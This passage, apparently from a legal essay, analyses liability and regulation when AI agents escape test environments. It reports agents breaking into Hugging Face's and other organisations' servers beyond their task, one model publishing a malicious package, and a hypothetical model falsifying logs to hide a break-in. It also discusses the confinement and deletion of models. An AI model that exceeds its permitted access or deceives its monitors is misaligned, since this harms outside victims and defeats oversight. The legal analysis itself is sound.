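Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags", standard metadata identifying an agent's owner and permissions. Tags would help with stray agents and honest mistakes. They would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents used other people's credentials, and an agent that does this need not show its own tag. For harm that nobody can trace, Weinstock suggests industry-financed insurance pools or a government compensation fund. These would pay the victim, but they would weaken the incentive to confine a model unless each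 developer's contribution depended on its safety record.

### When an agent's act counts as the company's

The rules about escape treat an agent as a dangerous thing. A claimant might also argue that the agent was doing OpenAI's work, so its act counts as OpenAI's. Employers are liable on this basis for their employees' wrongs, even if the employers themselves were careful. A delivery company is liable if its driver hits a cyclist while making deliveries, but not if he has borrowed the van for a weekend trip.

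An employer's liability for an employee's actions depends on whether the employee was doing the job. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published his colleagues' payroll data, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company. In an 1862 case, a bus company was held liable for a driver who disobeyed its express instructions by blocking a rival's bus, because he was still doing the company's business.

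OpenAI's agents mostly resemble the bus driver, because they attacked Hugging Face to get a better result in the test OpenAI had set them. A few drifted further, and one wrote in its recorded reasoning that it had "diverged" from the original task into helping the group. The analogy is incomplete, though, because an employer answers for a wrong its employee committed, and an agent, being legally an object, cannot commit one.

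Daniel Gervais and John Nay try to close this gap in a white paper that the law firm Jones Walker summarises on Mondaq. They call an AI system a "phantom agent" because its acts have legal effects although it is not a legal person. They point out that courts already assign intentions to companies, which have no minds. They argue that courts could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional and attribute it to a developer, deployer or user, without giving the system legal status.

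They propose five factors for deciding when to do so. One is autonomy, the gap between what a human directed and what the system did. Another is goal persistence, or how far the system kept pursuing an objective despite obstacles. The others are whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and the setting in which it was deployed. No court has adopted these factors as a test.

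The Hugging Face agents would score highly on autonomy, since OpenAI describes their actions as ones "that no human directed". They were also extremely persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some agents kept attacking for days after finding the right answer because they wrongly inferred that the scoring program required more. The setting was also dangerous, but nobody had come to rely on the agents, and their behaviour was only partly opaque because investigators could read their messages and recorded reasoning.

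The factors therefore suggest that the attack was intentional, but they are less helpful in deciding whose intention it was. That question is easy to answer here because one company both developed and deployed the model. Under the autonomy factor, a company may also, oddly, count as intending an act because its staff had so little to do with it. This is acceptable when the aim is to make somebody compensate the victim, but it would be a poor reason for a criminal conviction.

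### Intent and computer crime

Breaking into a computer is a crime only if the defendant had a particular state of mind. US federal law requires intentional access without authorisation. The English offence requires an intention to get access and knowledge that it is unauthorised. California's Penal Code section 502, on which LASST relies, covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes access to it. The same section lets the computer's owner sue for damages, including the cost of checking what the intruder changed, so it would also solve Hugging Face's problem with financial loss. LASST had to use the Unfair Competition Law as well because it does not own the computers.

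Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any employee wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. American courts sometimes treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. One team saw disallowed internet access in May, and others let the tests resume in July. Together, they arguably knew that agents could get out, which is less than knowing that agents would enter another company's servers.

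LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Wilful blindness means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. An internal email in which a manager decided not to look into the May incident might be enough to show this, but a failure to pass information between teams would not.

A court could instead look for the intent in the agents' own reasoning. One agent wrote during the attack that it was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". If a human hacker had written this, prosecutors would use it as evidence of intent.

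In the first of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its malicious package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation. A person who honestly believed that would probably lack the intent required for the crime. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, although in two of four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the third, an internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

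Anthropic's criminal liability would then depend on which model it happened to be testing. The model's written reasoning may also not reliably show what produced the action. And a developer could protect itself by training its models to write down less of their reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor. Until legislatures write a computer offence that covers reckless loss of control over an agent, it makes more sense to look for intent in the people who ran the test.

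### California's bar on the autonomy defence

California Civil Code section 1714.46 took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Air Canada had tried a version of this excuse before a Canadian tribunal, claiming that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument without relying on any special statute. The California section is more useful in a case like Hugging Face's, where a defendant could otherwise argue that an agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the harm, as a stranger's crime sometimes does.

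The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. Jones Walker describes the section as narrow, because it does not create strict liability and it lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI may not argue in court that the agents acted on their own, but it may still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that Hugging Face's security was partly to blame.

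LASST relies on the section for more than this. Its complaint argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI that caused the harm "and it is thus responsible". But knowledge is an element of the wrong under section 502. If OpenAI answers that none of its people knew about the intrusion, the court will have to decide whether that is the forbidden defence in different words or an ordinary denial that LASST has proved its case. The second reading seems better, because nothing in the section that forbids the defence excuses plaintiffs from proving knowledge.

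### Developers and contracted testers

In the Irregular incidents, at least two companies could be responsible for each escape. The developer supplied the model and wanted it tested, and the contractor built the environment meant to contain it. Meta and OpenAI both attributed their incidents to Irregular's misconfiguration. Irregular emphasised that what happened was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This is a mixed defence for a testing company, because a model needs less skill to leave a misconfigured environment than to break out of a secure one, but the misconfiguration makes the company responsible for it look more careless.

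Anthropic was less inclined to blame its contractor. It acknowledged that either company could have checked for internet access before the tests or watched the logs during them. It also noted that its own instructions may have affected the models' behavior by telling them they had no internet access. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", committing itself to engineering work without admitting liability.

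A company that hires an independent contractor is not normally liable for the contractor's negligence, so if only Irregular had been careless, a victim might have no negligence claim against Anthropic. An exception applies to especially dangerous work, for which the hirer remains responsible whoever carries it out, as the mill owner was in *Rylands*. Classifying these tests as abnormally dangerous would therefore remove the need to prove fault and also prevent developers from shifting liability to a contractor along with the work. On the facts Anthropic reported, a victim may not need the exception, because Anthropic's own failure to check or monitor could be negligent.

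Like terms of use, the testing contract does not bind outsiders. Suppose a model's escape costs an outside company $3 million, the developer and tester were both careless, and their contract caps the tester's liability to the developer at $500,000. Under the rule many American states apply to financial losses, that company can collect the full $3 million from the developer. The developer can then recover at most $500,000 from the tester, so it bears at least $2.5 million itself. Without the cap, a court might have made the tester pay half.

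The contract can still affect the victim in practice. If the tester alone was careless and is a small start-up, the victim's chance of getting paid may depend on whether the contract required the tester to carry insurance. The terms can also serve as evidence of what each company should have checked. If a clause makes the tester responsible for network isolation, a developer that never asked for proof of isolation will have trouble explaining why.

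Victims also have to find out that something happened. Meta learned of its model's break-in from Irregular. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. If a testing contract required both companies to keep incidents confidential, victims like these might never learn that they had anyone to sue, unless an incident-reporting statute overrode the confidentiality clause.

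## Public regulation: which models and which companies the rules reach

An incident-reporting statute must specify who reports and what triggers the duty. A legislature can attach duties to a product when it goes on the market, to a company above a certain size, or to an activity. A car manufacturer needs approval before it sells a new car but may crash prototypes on its own track without it. A large bank answers to its regulator whether or not it launches anything new, and a laboratory that keeps anthrax needs permission even if it sells nothing.

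Whether a statute covers a model still inside the laboratory depends on what triggers the statute. One triggered by sale would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because that model was unreleased. Product liability law would not have covered it either, for the same reason.

### The EU AI Act and internal use

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates products. It covers AI systems, such as chatbots and hiring tools, and, separately, general-purpose models, on which many different systems can run. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines two events that determine when the Act applies. "Placing on the market" means first supplying a system or model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to its first user or for the supplier's "own use in the Union". The Act applies to systems after either event,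 but to general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission counts loss of control over a model as a systemic risk, so these rules come fairly close to a duty to confine the model.

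Two exclusions cover research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions.

The Act does not clearly state whether it covers a model that its developer uses only in-house. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question but argues that it often does. A developer that gives its European staff a new coding agent has supplied an AI system for its own use in the Union. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a developer also places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers rarely use a model outside such a system, so most in-house use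 would qualify. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover weak, specialised models in internal systems but miss the most capable ones.

One argument against coverage is that the word "market" does not ordinarily suggest a company's own offices. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used before release for research, development or prototyping. Recital 97 exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

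Whether that last exemption applies probably depends on what the work is for. If engineers in Dublin use an unreleased model to write the software behind the company's chatbot, the company will struggle to argue that their work is inessential to its product. It has a better argument if they use the model to tidy up internal memos. The Commission's guidelines also list some internal uses as examples of placing a model on the market. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

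The exclusion for science is narrower than it looks. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats work as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study it would be exempt, but a model used to improve a company's next commercial model would not. He admits that size is a doubtful test, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large.

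Some duties begin before release. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of expecting that it will. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Act defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market or puts a system into service, so a developer that trains a dangerous model and shelves it might never count as its provider.

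### The Commission's power to recall a model

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to act against general-purpose models themselves, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. It may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's official text, *Article 93*, also provides for talks beforehand, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

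Despite the word "request", Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a power to require action. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion that ignored a request would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

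The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer of a hosted model could comply within minutes by refusing requests from European customers, but the developer of an open-weight model could not recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A recall does not require the developer to delete its own copy. The developer could keep testing the model on its own servers, just as a carmaker may still test a recalled car. Recall therefore protects the public better against misuse by a model's customers than against the model's escape. Before recalling a model that its developer has never supplied to anyone, the Commission would have to show that in-house use had placed the model on the market.

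### State laws that regulate developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers. According to PolicyRisk, it covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds rules for those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Some duties, such as publishing a report on a new model, begin at release, but many do not.

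The law addresses catastrophic risk from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), so even a model that nobody is running can count. The risk must be that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

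SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks, including risks from internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of internal-use risks, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The law does not require an independent audit, but developers must disclose what part any outside evaluators played.

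Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer therefore cannot avoid reporting just because it has not sold the model.

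New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also put duties on developers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

### An escape before the first sale

Suppose a Californian developer with revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Before anyone outside the company has used it, the model breaks out of a hacking test and enters the servers of a German logistics company. The model copies files and causes $4 million in damage. Nobody is hurt, and its weights never leave the developer's machines.

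| Law | Does it cover the model? | What must the developer do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not during testing, but arguably if European staff already use the model for their work | If covered, reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report any serious incident |
| SB 53 | Yes | Manage the risks of internal use, send summaries to the state, and report the escape if it meets the definition of a critical safety incident |
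| RAISE Act | From 2027, if the developer does enough in New York for the statute to apply | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report |

Under the EU Act, the developer would rely on the exclusion for testing before release. The German company might reply that the test became a real-world test, and so fell outside the exclusion, when the model reached its servers. This reply is weak because the Act defines real-world testing as a way of gathering reliable data about a system's intended use, and the developer never meant to test the model there.

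The developer's position is worse if engineers in Munich had already been using the model for two months to write commercial software, because the developer would then arguably have put an AI system into service and placed the model on the market. It would still have to report the escape only if the escape was a serious incident, which for property means "serious harm". The Act does not give a figure, so it is unclear whether $4 million would be enough.

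SB 53 clearly applies to the developer, but it may not require a report. The California State Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Stealing or tampering with the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same is true of a loss of control. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or if damage exceeds $1 billion. This escape meets none of these conditions.

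The fourth kind is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer might have to report the escape if the model had falsified its activity log to hide the break-in. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but a hacking test normally has a different purpose. If the model had escaped through an open network connection without hiding anything, the developer would probably not have to report it under this law.

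SB 53 covers the right company but sets a high threshold for reporting. This means the state doesn't have to read about every minor fault, but regulators could miss small accidents that would warn them of serious ones. The developer would still have to consider other laws, such as those on computer crime and data breaches.

None of these laws clearly allows officials to order a developer to switch off a model it is only testing. When the US government wanted to restrict access to a model quickly in June 2026, it used export controls.

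### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

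The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process.

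On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

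The first letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had fairly regularly sent similar letters about chips, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. No other agency reviewed the order, and the official in charge of export controls told Congress that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

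The order's legality depends largely on whether Anthropic was exporting a technology or providing a service. Sending the weights abroad would probably be an export, but customers of a hosted model never receive the weights. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests the department lacked this power.

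Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible objection: if a foreign laboratory can imitate a model by training on its answers (distillation), giving it access might amount to handing over the technology. The essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

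The analogy is good but not decisive. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by querying them, so the risk is more than theoretical. The remedy should fit that risk, however. Commerce could have targeted customers who send enormous numbers of queries, but its order also covered a Canadian student asking for help with an essay.

No court decided the question. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that an American customer sued, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use the model. The customer dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The order had already worked, because Anthropic complied on the day it arrived. A legally doubtful order can confine a hosted model for as long as its developer chooses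 to comply rather than challenge it. The order would have achieved much less if Anthropic had published the model's weights.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has gone further than suspension and required companies to delete models in several settlements. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had to delete facial recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete models built with data it had collected unlawfully from children. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a similar order about its facial recognition system.

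These orders rest mainly on the idea that a company should not keep what it gained by misusing people's data. They do not depend on whether the model might escape or attack anyone, and a company could lawfully train an equally dangerous replacement on properly collected data. The companies also agreed to the terms, so the settlements are weak evidence of what a court would impose on an unwilling developer.

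If a model cost $1 billion to train and only a small amount of its training data was misused, a court would probably hesitate to order its deletion. It could order retraining or damages instead. An immediate threat to life would be a much stronger reason for deletion, but the FTC settlements do not by themselves establish a power to order deletion for that reason.

### Whether ownership shields a developer

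A developer might object that its model is private property protected by the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property for public use. This protection can apply to trade secrets.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide manufacturer Monsanto objected when the Environmental Protection Agency planned to disclose the company's safety data and use it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the data could be property because state law protected it as a trade secret. A federal statute had promised confidentiality from 1972 to 1978, so breaking that promise for data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data submitted later, because it knew the new disclosure rules and accepted them in return for permission to sell pesticides.

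If the government collected a model's weights under a promise of secrecy and then published them, the developer would have a strong claim against it. A law that announced disclosure rules in advance, as a condition of selling models, would be safer from such a claim, because disclosure could be defended as a fair exchange for permission to sell. A duty to hand over the weights of a model the developer never sells would be harder to defend this way, because the developer is not asking for that permission.

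Even a successful claim normally leads to compensation and does not stop the government from acting. The Court told Monsanto to seek compensation after the disclosure instead of blocking it. Ownership could therefore make a rule expensive for the state, but would not let the developer block it.

Most safety rules would not require the government to compensate owners. When a regulation limits the use of property without seizing it, American courts usually consider its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. A rule requiring a dangerous model to run on isolated machines leaves the developer with the model, the trade secret and many ways to use them. The Supreme Court has also said that owners of personal property, as opposed to land, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

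A state may not have to pay compensation even when it orders property destroyed. Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease harmful to nearby apple orchards, and in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) the Supreme Court did not require it to pay for the value of the trees. A state that ordered a developer to delete a model that kept breaking into hospital computer systems could make a similar argument. The developer would have a much stronger claim for compensation if the government instead seized the model for its own military use, because the government would be acquiring something valuable.

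Customers have even less protection than owners. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steel company's output, so a customer lost the benefit of its contract to buy steel at a good price. The Supreme Court refused to compensate the customer because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it over. A business that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days would face the same problem.

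Secrecy gives developers only a little protection against inspection. The federal trade secret statute does not prohibit lawful government activity, so a developer cannot sue an inspector under it for carrying out a lawful inspection. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers access to farms, but it distinguished ordinary health and safety inspections, which generally do not require compensation.

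The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, is a better defence against surprise visits. Before searching a business, inspectors normally need a warrant or must give the business a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Supreme Court has recognised only a few, such as mining and firearms dealing. A legislature could avoid most of the difficulty by creating a quick procedure for warrants.

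Regulators can also protect secrets by keeping what they learn confidential. SB 53 exempts certain reports from California's public records law, according to Sidley. The exemption weakens a developer's claim that reporting destroys its trade secrets. But the public can't read the exempted reports, so it has to trust the state to act on any warnings in them.

Free speech is a more promising argument against some rules. American courts have treated computer code as speech, but they allow the government to regulate what the code does. The argument is therefore weaker against a duty to isolate a model that attacks other computers than against a duty to publish opinions about controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

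SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework could face a similar challenge, though a description of how a company secures its weights is closer to ordinary safety information. A requirement to report incidents confidentially would be even easier to defend. Speech law could also limit which statutes the government could use for a future suspension. US sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which the Harvard Law Review essay suggests might include Fable and its outputs. This protection would not depend on ownership, because an American company can claim free speech rights in what it publishes even when someone else owns the material.

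## Whether confinement of a model can be challenged on the model's behalf

A developer can raise constitutional objections when a government orders it to restrict or delete a model. But when the developer chooses to isolate the model or switch it off, nobody can object in court on the model's behalf. A human prisoner, by contrast, or someone acting for them, can petition a judge for habeas corpus. The judge can order the custodian to justify the confinement, and orders the prisoner's release if there is no lawful ground for it.

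Habeas corpus can be used against private individuals as well as the state. *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015), a ruling by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, cites the example of an elderly woman whose captors had allegedly taken her from her apartment and hidden her from friends and family.

Only persons can use habeas corpus, because it enforces a right to liberty and legal objects have no rights. A model is legally property, so a developer that moves it to an isolated server has not imprisoned anyone under the law. Animals are the closest test of whether courts would relax this rule, because they are also property and the evidence that some of them have an inner life is much stronger than the evidence for any model.

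### Chimpanzees and elephants in court

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American non-profit, has petitioned for the release of chimpanzees and elephants in several states since 2013. It argued that animals with such complex minds have a right to liberty, and did not allege that the custodians in its main cases were breaking welfare laws.

*Stanley* concerned Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees that Stony Brook University kept for research on how primates move. Justice Barbara Jaffe made the university defend itself in court without first deciding whether chimpanzees were persons. She also held that the organisation could bring the case, because New York's statute lets anyone act for a captive. But she ruled for the university because an appeal court had already decided, in the case of a chimpanzee called Tommy, that chimpanzees are not persons, according to Famous Trials' *Transcript*. The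 appeal court reasoned that they cannot bear legal duties. Jaffe also thought the question belonged to the legislature or the state's highest court, as an article from the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, points out.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, answered the question in June 2022 in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*. Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for about 45 years and was kept alone because she did not get on with the zoo's only other elephant. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted her moved to a sanctuary, but the court refused by five votes to two.

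Chief Judge Janet DiFiore wrote that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans", so an animal's intelligence makes no difference. She added that animals cannot bear legal duties. Companies can, but they cannot use habeas corpus either, because nobody can hold a company in custody. She also thought that a ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and would leave judges with no clear standard for deciding which species qualified. Finally, the organisation was asking only to move Happy from one confinement to another, not to free her.

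In January 2025, all six participating judges of the Colorado Supreme Court rejected a habeas petition for five elderly African elephants in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025). By then the Nonhuman Rights Project had lost every habeas petition it had brought in the United States.

The Colorado ruling depended mainly on the wording of the state's habeas statute, which is open to "any person". Colorado's general definition of "person" includes companies and other legal entities, but the judges read the habeas statute as limited to human beings. They expected the legislature to be explicit about a change as large as letting animals sue. The trial judge had also found that the organisation was not a suitable "next friend", someone who may litigate for a person unable to do so. It had not shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the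 elephants.

### The dissents in Happy's case

Judge Rowan Wilson thought the majority was wrong to ask whether Happy, an elephant, is a "person". English and American judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people while the law classed them as property, so ownership alone could not defeat a petition. He also rejected the argument that only those who can bear duties can have rights, since babies have rights but no duties. He would have let a judge weigh Happy's interest in leaving against the zoo's interest in keeping her.

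Judge Jenny Rivera based the right to liberty on autonomy. In a passage of her dissent quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, she appealed to "history, logic, justice, and our humanity" and compared Happy with humans who had used the procedure while lacking full legal rights.

The history only partly supports the dissenters, because everyone those judges freed was a human being. The majority called the comparison with an elephant "odious". But Wilson's narrower point, that ownership alone does not defeat a habeas petition, still stands and applies to AI as well. A developer would win because the model is not human, not just by proving that it owned the weights.

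Wilson also pointed to courts abroad. In 2016 an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia and sent her to a sanctuary in Brazil. A Colombian court granted habeas corpus to a bear in 2017, but Colombia's Constitutional Court later ruled against the bear.

### How the reasoning would apply to a model

If habeas corpus requires a human being, no one can use it on a model's behalf, even with proof that the model is conscious. The Colorado ruling suggests that giving AI systems the kind of legal personhood companies have would not change this. They would need the status of natural persons, or a habeas statute that expressly included them.

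The argument about duties is weaker against a model than against an elephant, because a model can read a court order and its developer can train it to comply. But a court has no way to hold a model to account for disobeying, since the model owns nothing the court could take. If a legislature let models hold money and made them liable for their debts, this objection would be much weaker.

The problem of release is worse for a model because it runs only on hardware that somebody controls. A judge could give it a different custodian or more access to networks but could not set it free. Publishing the weights would give everyone copies, including people who might treat them worse. Habeas corpus deals only with custody, so an advocate who wanted to prevent a model's retraining or deletion would need an injunction (a court order forbidding an act), based on a right that the model does not currently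 have.

The dissenters' approaches lead to different results. The experts in Happy's case called elephants autonomous because a "non-observable, internal cognitive process", rather than reflex, directs their behaviour. A model that reasons before it acts might meet that definition, so a right based on autonomy could extend to AI quite easily.

Under Wilson's balancing test, a dangerous model would probably lose. He thought Happy's confinement had "little or no social benefit", whereas a developer that isolates a model after it has broken into someone else's servers is protecting the public. A harmless retired model that its developer wanted to delete to save disk space would have a better case, if there were some reason to think it had interests.

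### Property that its owner may not mistreat

Although Happy lost, the Bronx Zoo could not treat her however it liked. DiFiore wrote that animals are not persons but are also not the equivalent of "things" or "objects", and she listed New York statutes that punish people who torture, neglect or abandon them. New York law also lets a judge in a divorce consider what is best for the couple's pet, and it allows only accredited zoos and wildlife sanctuaries to use elephants in entertainment.

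DiFiore was describing limits on what owners may do, which a legislature can make as strict or as loose as it likes. This does not contradict a remark by Jaffe, another judge, quoted by Alexander and colleagues, that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" way. Jaffe meant the capacity to hold rights, which an entity either has or lacks.

Wilson argued that cruelty statutes give animals rights, because a duty not to torture a dog implies that the dog has a right not to be tortured. The usual view is that owners owe these duties only to other people. In practice, the disagreement matters mostly for who can go to court. If a farmer starves his cattle, a prosecutor can charge him, but if the prosecutor declines, nobody can normally sue in the cattle's name.

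A legislature can also protect property that has no feelings. US copyright law forbids owners to destroy certain artworks of "recognized stature" without the artist's consent. In 2018 a New York judge awarded 21 graffiti artists $6.75 million after a landlord whitewashed their work on his own buildings. A similar statute could stop developers from deleting historically important models, whether or not those models have feelings.

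### What a rule for models would need

A cruelty law for models would need some evidence that they can suffer. Nobody in Happy's case seriously disputed that elephants have emotions and are self-aware. A model's descriptions of pain are the most obvious evidence that it suffers, but also the least reliable, because a system trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Animal behavior, such as an octopus guarding a wound, doesn't have this problem because the animal didn't learn it from human writing.

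Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that no test can settle by itself whether an AI is conscious, because someone always has to judge whether the quality the test measures amounts to consciousness. But this is also true of animals, and legislatures have legislated without certainty about them. In 2022 the United Kingdom included octopuses and crabs in its animal sentience law after a scientific review found good evidence, but not proof, that they are sentient.

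In a paper that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Sentience, Civil Rights, and the Low Bar* (2026), Travis Gilly would require strong evidence to assert that a system is sentient, but much less to give it some consideration. He does not assert that any current system is sentient. The evidence needed for consideration should depend on how burdensome the protection is. A small chance of sentience might justify storing a retired model's weights, which is cheap, but a right never to be switched off would need far better evidence.

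Another difficulty is identifying an individual, because a habeas petition concerns a particular captive. A prosecutor in a cruelty case, by contrast, has to prove only what somebody did to an animal. A model has no obvious equivalent of what Alexander and colleagues call a legal identity, which for human beings begins with the registration of a birth and ends with a death certificate.

Suppose a developer withdraws a model while 10,000 copies are running, and stores the weights. If the individual is the weights, it still exists. If each running copy is an individual, the developer has ended 10,000 of them, and its customers end more whenever they close a conversation. A statute would have to define which of these is the individual, because the definition determines whether switching off a copy is routine or unlawful.

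Someone would also have to bring the case. If models were persons, any campaign group could petition for one under New York's rule as Jaffe read it. The Colorado trial judge's stricter approach would require the group to be better placed to speak for the model than the developer, which trained it and knows the most about it. Unlike an elephant, a model could state its own wishes, but its developer can change them by retraining it.

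A legislature could appoint an independent guardian for a model, or let a charity sue on its behalf. In a 2004 case about whales and dolphins, a federal appeals court said that the Constitution did not prevent Congress from letting animals sue in their own names, although Congress had not done so. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably let models sue in their own names.

### Anthropic's promises to its models

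Anthropic has made some promises about how it will treat its models, though it has no legal duty to do so. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 to describe how it wants Claude to behave, the company compares Claude to an employee who follows reasonable instructions without needing a reason for each one. It also acknowledges that the comparison fails in some ways, because Claude does not consent to its work as a human does, cannot quit and is not paid. Anthropic accepts that these differences would raise serious ethical concerns if Claude's welfare matters for its own sake.

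Lawfare highlights the constitution's related comparison of Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* objects that people trust experienced professionals partly because clients can sue them, employers can fire them and licensing bodies can strike them off, while Claude faces none of these consequences.

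These failures all occur because an employment contract needs two persons, and Claude is legally an object, which can neither claim wages nor pay damages. The employee comparison guides Claude's behaviour but creates no employment rights.

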